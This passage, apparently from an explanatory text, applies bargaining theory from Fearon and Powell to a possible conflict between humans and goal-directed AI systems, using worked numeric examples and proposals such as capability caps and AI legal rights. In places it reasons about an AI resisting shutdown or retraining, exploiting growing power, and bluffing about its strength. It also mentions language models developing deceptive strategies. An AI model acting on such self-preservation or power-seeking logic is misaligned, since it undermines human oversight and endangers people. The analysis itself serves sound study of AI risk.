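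The two approaches predict different clash rates for North and South. If pairs of agents play the symmetric equilibrium, they will clash about 16% of the time, and the rate will change predictably with how much a clash harms them. In DiGiovanni's account, the rate could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how confident the agents are. His account is more realistic about uncertainty but much harder to refute until somebody specifies which beliefs the agents will have. He accepts that specifying them is difficult, and suggests looking at which divisions stand out as obvious and what kinds of beliefs competition among agents would favour.

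No published experiment seems to have tested these claims on systems that can really bind themselves and verify each other's commitments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs that could read each other's code, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge. This setup is close to a program game, but it doesn't test whether agents would choose to remain uninformed.

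Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave learning agents a way to bind themselves. Each agent proposed an action, saw the other proposals, and then decided whether to commit to the joint plan, which took effect only if everyone agreed. These agents earned more than agents trained with several other methods. However, they could not race to commit first, because no agent could bind itself alone or before seeing the others' proposals.

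Cobben and colleagues saw more crashes in the game of chicken after they mentioned a binding contract. This is a weak warning sign, because the models had only one sentence about the contract in a prompt and could not inspect or enforce it.

A more direct test would have agents play the supercomputer game on a server where they could read each other's programs before choosing their own. In half the games, the server would notify an agent that the other had looked. If DiGiovanni's explanation is right, agents should look less often and clash more in those games.

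## Humans and AI systems when the balance of power is shifting

The agents bargaining for North and South were equally matched, and neither expected that to change. People who bargain with AI systems may expect their own position to weaken, because the systems keep improving. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states, where a declining country may attack a rising one while it still can. A few philosophers and legal scholars now apply that theory to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. No such conflict has happened, so the evidence comes from wars between states and from reasoning with theoretical models.

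### Why a settlement should beat a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when fighting wastes resources. Suppose two states can divide 100 dollars by agreement, or each pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth an average of 30 dollars to each state (50 − 20), so any split that gives each more than 30 dollars is better for both than fighting.

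Let p be the first side's chance of winning a fight, and let c1 and c2 be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. Both prefer a settlement if the first side's share is between p − c1 and p + c2. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but it doesn't have to fight to get it.

This result assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks dividing the prize is rarely a serious problem, since states can pay compensation or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

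A settlement can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each state is certain of victory, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan knew more about both armies, but simply claiming to be strong would not have convinced Russia, and explaining its plans could have ruined them.

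### How a shift in power destroys the settlement

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose humans and a group of AI systems are dividing resources worth 1 in total, with a tenth available now and the rest later. Humans would win a conflict with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 later. The winner takes everything that remains, but each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of that value by fighting.

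Fighting now is worth 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, to humans and 0.1 to the AI side. Both would do better with a lasting 80–20 split. But once the AI side is stronger, it will want to renegotiate. Humans could then get only 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, of the remaining value by fighting, so if the AI side makes the offers, it has no reason to give them more than that. Even if it lets humans have everything available now, peace is worth at most

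0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Humans therefore fight, although a conflict leaves both sides worse off than the 80–20 split would. The AI side would be willing to promise to keep to that split, but it cannot commit itself to not using the strength it will have later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the most a rising side can credibly promise is to give up everything now and, later, everything except what it could win by force. The AI side could later win 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the remaining value by force, which leaves 0.4 for humans. Peace is then worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 to humans. They would get this much if they made the later offers themselves, and it is still less than 0.7.

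The table shows the most that peace can offer humans for different sizes of shift. They fight if it is below 0.7.

| Humans' later chance of winning | AI side makes the later offers | Humans make the later offers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no shift) | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.46 |

If the balance of power does not shift, peace holds. An agreement that gives humans 0.8 and the AI side 0.2 leaves each with more than it could get by fighting, both now and later, so neither side gains by breaking it.

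Fearon points out that a declining side may fight even if it does not fear a later attack. Humans in the example fight because the peace they would have to accept later is so poor. The AI side gains by waiting, because fighting now would bring it 0.1, while fighting later would bring it 60% of the remaining value. Delay hurts only the declining side here, whereas in a war of attrition it hurts both. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, notes that power shifts can create incentives either to attack first or to wait. A rising side that expects an attack may also strike first.

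A slow shift is much less dangerous. Suppose the humans' chance of winning falls by three percentage points a round, and each round carries a tenth of the remaining value. The AI side can then keep the peace by giving humans 97% of the first round's value, 94% of the second's, and so on, even if it makes all the offers. If the chance falls by five percentage points a round, even giving humans all of the first round's value is not enough.

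Historians disagree about how often this motive has caused wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

Peace can also fail without a shift in power if it is expensive to maintain. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one patient side prefers to fight if the two sides spend more on guarding against each other than a war would destroy. In the example, a war would destroy a fifth of the total value.

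### Goldstein's case for expecting conflict

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both kinds of bargaining failure are especially likely between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have as little reason to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill.

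His first concern is that neither side could estimate its chances well. A test score doesn't translate into a probability of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier conflicts of this kind to learn from. AI systems are also opaque. Their strategies emerge from training instead of being written by a programmer, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

Uncertainty prevents a settlement only if the two sides' estimates of their chances conflict, since both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 80% and the AI side puts its own at 50%. After subtracting losses of 0.1 each, they expect 0.7 and 0.4 from fighting, which adds up to more than the total of 1 they could divide. Goldstein expects such disagreements because humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, many people may underestimate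 AI systems, and either side may bluff. On Fearon's strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain such a disagreement, so the first two reasons describe errors of judgement. Better measurement could correct those errors, but it might not expose a bluff.

Goldstein's second concern is that neither side could make convincing promises while AI systems were improving. Their performance rises fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AI systems that help to build their successors could speed up progress. Sudden jumps leave no time for the gradual payments that kept the peace in the slow version of the example.

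Some bargains would themselves shift power. AI systems would gain power if humans let them improve themselves, and lose it if they accepted an off-switch. Either side may refuse a small concession because it expects the other to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Both countries lost more in the war that followed than they wanted to.

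Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare each other's civilians or stop at a river, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory to spare in return. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. A side then does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too.

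His remedies include better measurement, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and a cap on how fast their capabilities grow. He also makes the more unusual proposals of giving AI systems a physical territory or including them in democratic institutions. In the worked example, a cap that kept the humans' later chance of winning at about 77% would preserve peace even if the AI side made all the later offers. The AI side would have a reason to accept the cap because it would get about 0.3, three times what it could expect from a conflict. But someone would have to enforce the cap, and AI developers already find it hard to agree among themselves to slow down. The self-binding programs from the previous section might help if humans could verify them.

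### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the system would have a reason to resist being shut down or retrained. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. If each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from mutual attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and the opponent gets 0, both sides attack.

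Threatening to punish AI systems would add little deterrence, because they already expect to be turned off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as the systems grew stronger, and the right would help one side only at the other's expense. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would fail too, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

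Ordinary trade is different because each exchange can benefit both sides and is small enough for a court to enforce. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. If future trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each side, a side no longer gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Each side would keep the peace if it thought the probability that the other would do so was more than one-third.

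This remedy requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they may, even if AI systems become better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. The system gives up 10 reports for each inspection it does, so both gain if it gives the person five reports for doing one. But people might not earn enough to live on, and AI systems might gain more by taking their land and energy than by trading with them.

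### What formal models add

According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a peaceful equilibrium can exist if a powerful AI system would lose by confronting humans. Humans then have little reason to shut it down, because they would lose the benefits it provides.

That condition isn't sufficient when power is shifting. In the worked example, the AI side always prefers a settlement to a fight, yet humans attack because the later settlement would be so bad for them. Trade may not solve this problem. Suppose peaceful trade would raise the later value by 30%, and a conflict would destroy that gain. If humans make the later offers, they can keep the whole gain, and peace is worth up to 0.73 to them, just enough to prevent a conflict. If the AI side makes the later offers, it can keep the gain for itself because humans can still get only 0.2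 by fighting, so peace is still worth at most 0.28 to them. Rights for AI systems would therefore preserve peace only if something protected the humans' share, such as competition among AI systems for human services or a court that could still enforce its rulings.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humans can no longer enforce a cooperative equilibrium once AI systems surpass them. It also finds that current AI development lacks three conditions for cooperation. Developers cannot read their systems' goals, and the systems have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with humans who break an agreement.

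### Rights that speed up the shift

Property rights could also make AI systems stronger, for example by letting them buy more computing power. Suppose humans would have a 70% chance of winning a later fight if AI systems had no property rights, and a 50% chance if they did. If humans make the later offers, peace without rights is worth up to 0.82 to them, so it can hold. With rights, peace is worth only 0.64 to them before any gains from trade, and they would fight. For peace to hold, trade would have to add about 7% to the later value, with humans receiving the whole gain.

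The choice of which rights to give AI systems affects how much bargaining power humans keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI system should have an inalienable right to own its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computing resources it needs to exist. This right would protect the system from being switched off, but it would take away much of humans' present bargaining power. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) instead proposes balancing rights against safety and requiring due process. That would preserve more of humans' power, but AI systems would have to trust humans to follow the process.

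### Many parties and unclear timing

Humans don't necessarily act as one party, and neither do AI systems. Goldstein replies that a conflict wouldn't require an AI government, since loosely coordinated systems could still fight something like a civil war. He also suggests that building AI systems in very different ways might make it harder for them to act together.

Divisions among humans could make conflict more likely. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war because victory helps it stay there. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving if it fights and wins but a 50% chance if it settles, and it values only what it controls. A conflict worth 0.7 to humans is worth about 0.63 to the government, while a settlement that gave humans everything, worth 1 to them, would be worth only 0.5 to the government. Human states may also fight each other. *Will competition over advanced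 AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a country that expects a rival to develop superintelligence first.

A more basic objection is that AI systems may have no lasting aims that conflict with human ones, and so no reason to exploit their later strength. Escalation in Payne's simulated crises is weak evidence of such aims, because his instructions gave the models their aims. Suppose fighting now is worth 0.7 to humans whether or not the system has hostile aims, and humans would keep all the later value if it has none. If the AI side makes the later offers, humans should keep the peace as long as they think hostile aims are less than about 42% likely. If they wrongly put the chance higher, they would start an unnecessary conflict.

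The example also assumes that humans have a clear last chance to act and know the odds before and after the shift. In reality, the balance could change between rounds of tests, and humans might discover their decline only after it was too late to fight on good terms. Uncertainty doesn't remove the motive to act early. If the later chance of winning is equally likely to be 80% or 30%, peace is worth at most about 0.69 to humans, still slightly less than fighting. But if they could learn which chance they would face before the shift, they would do better to wait for that information.
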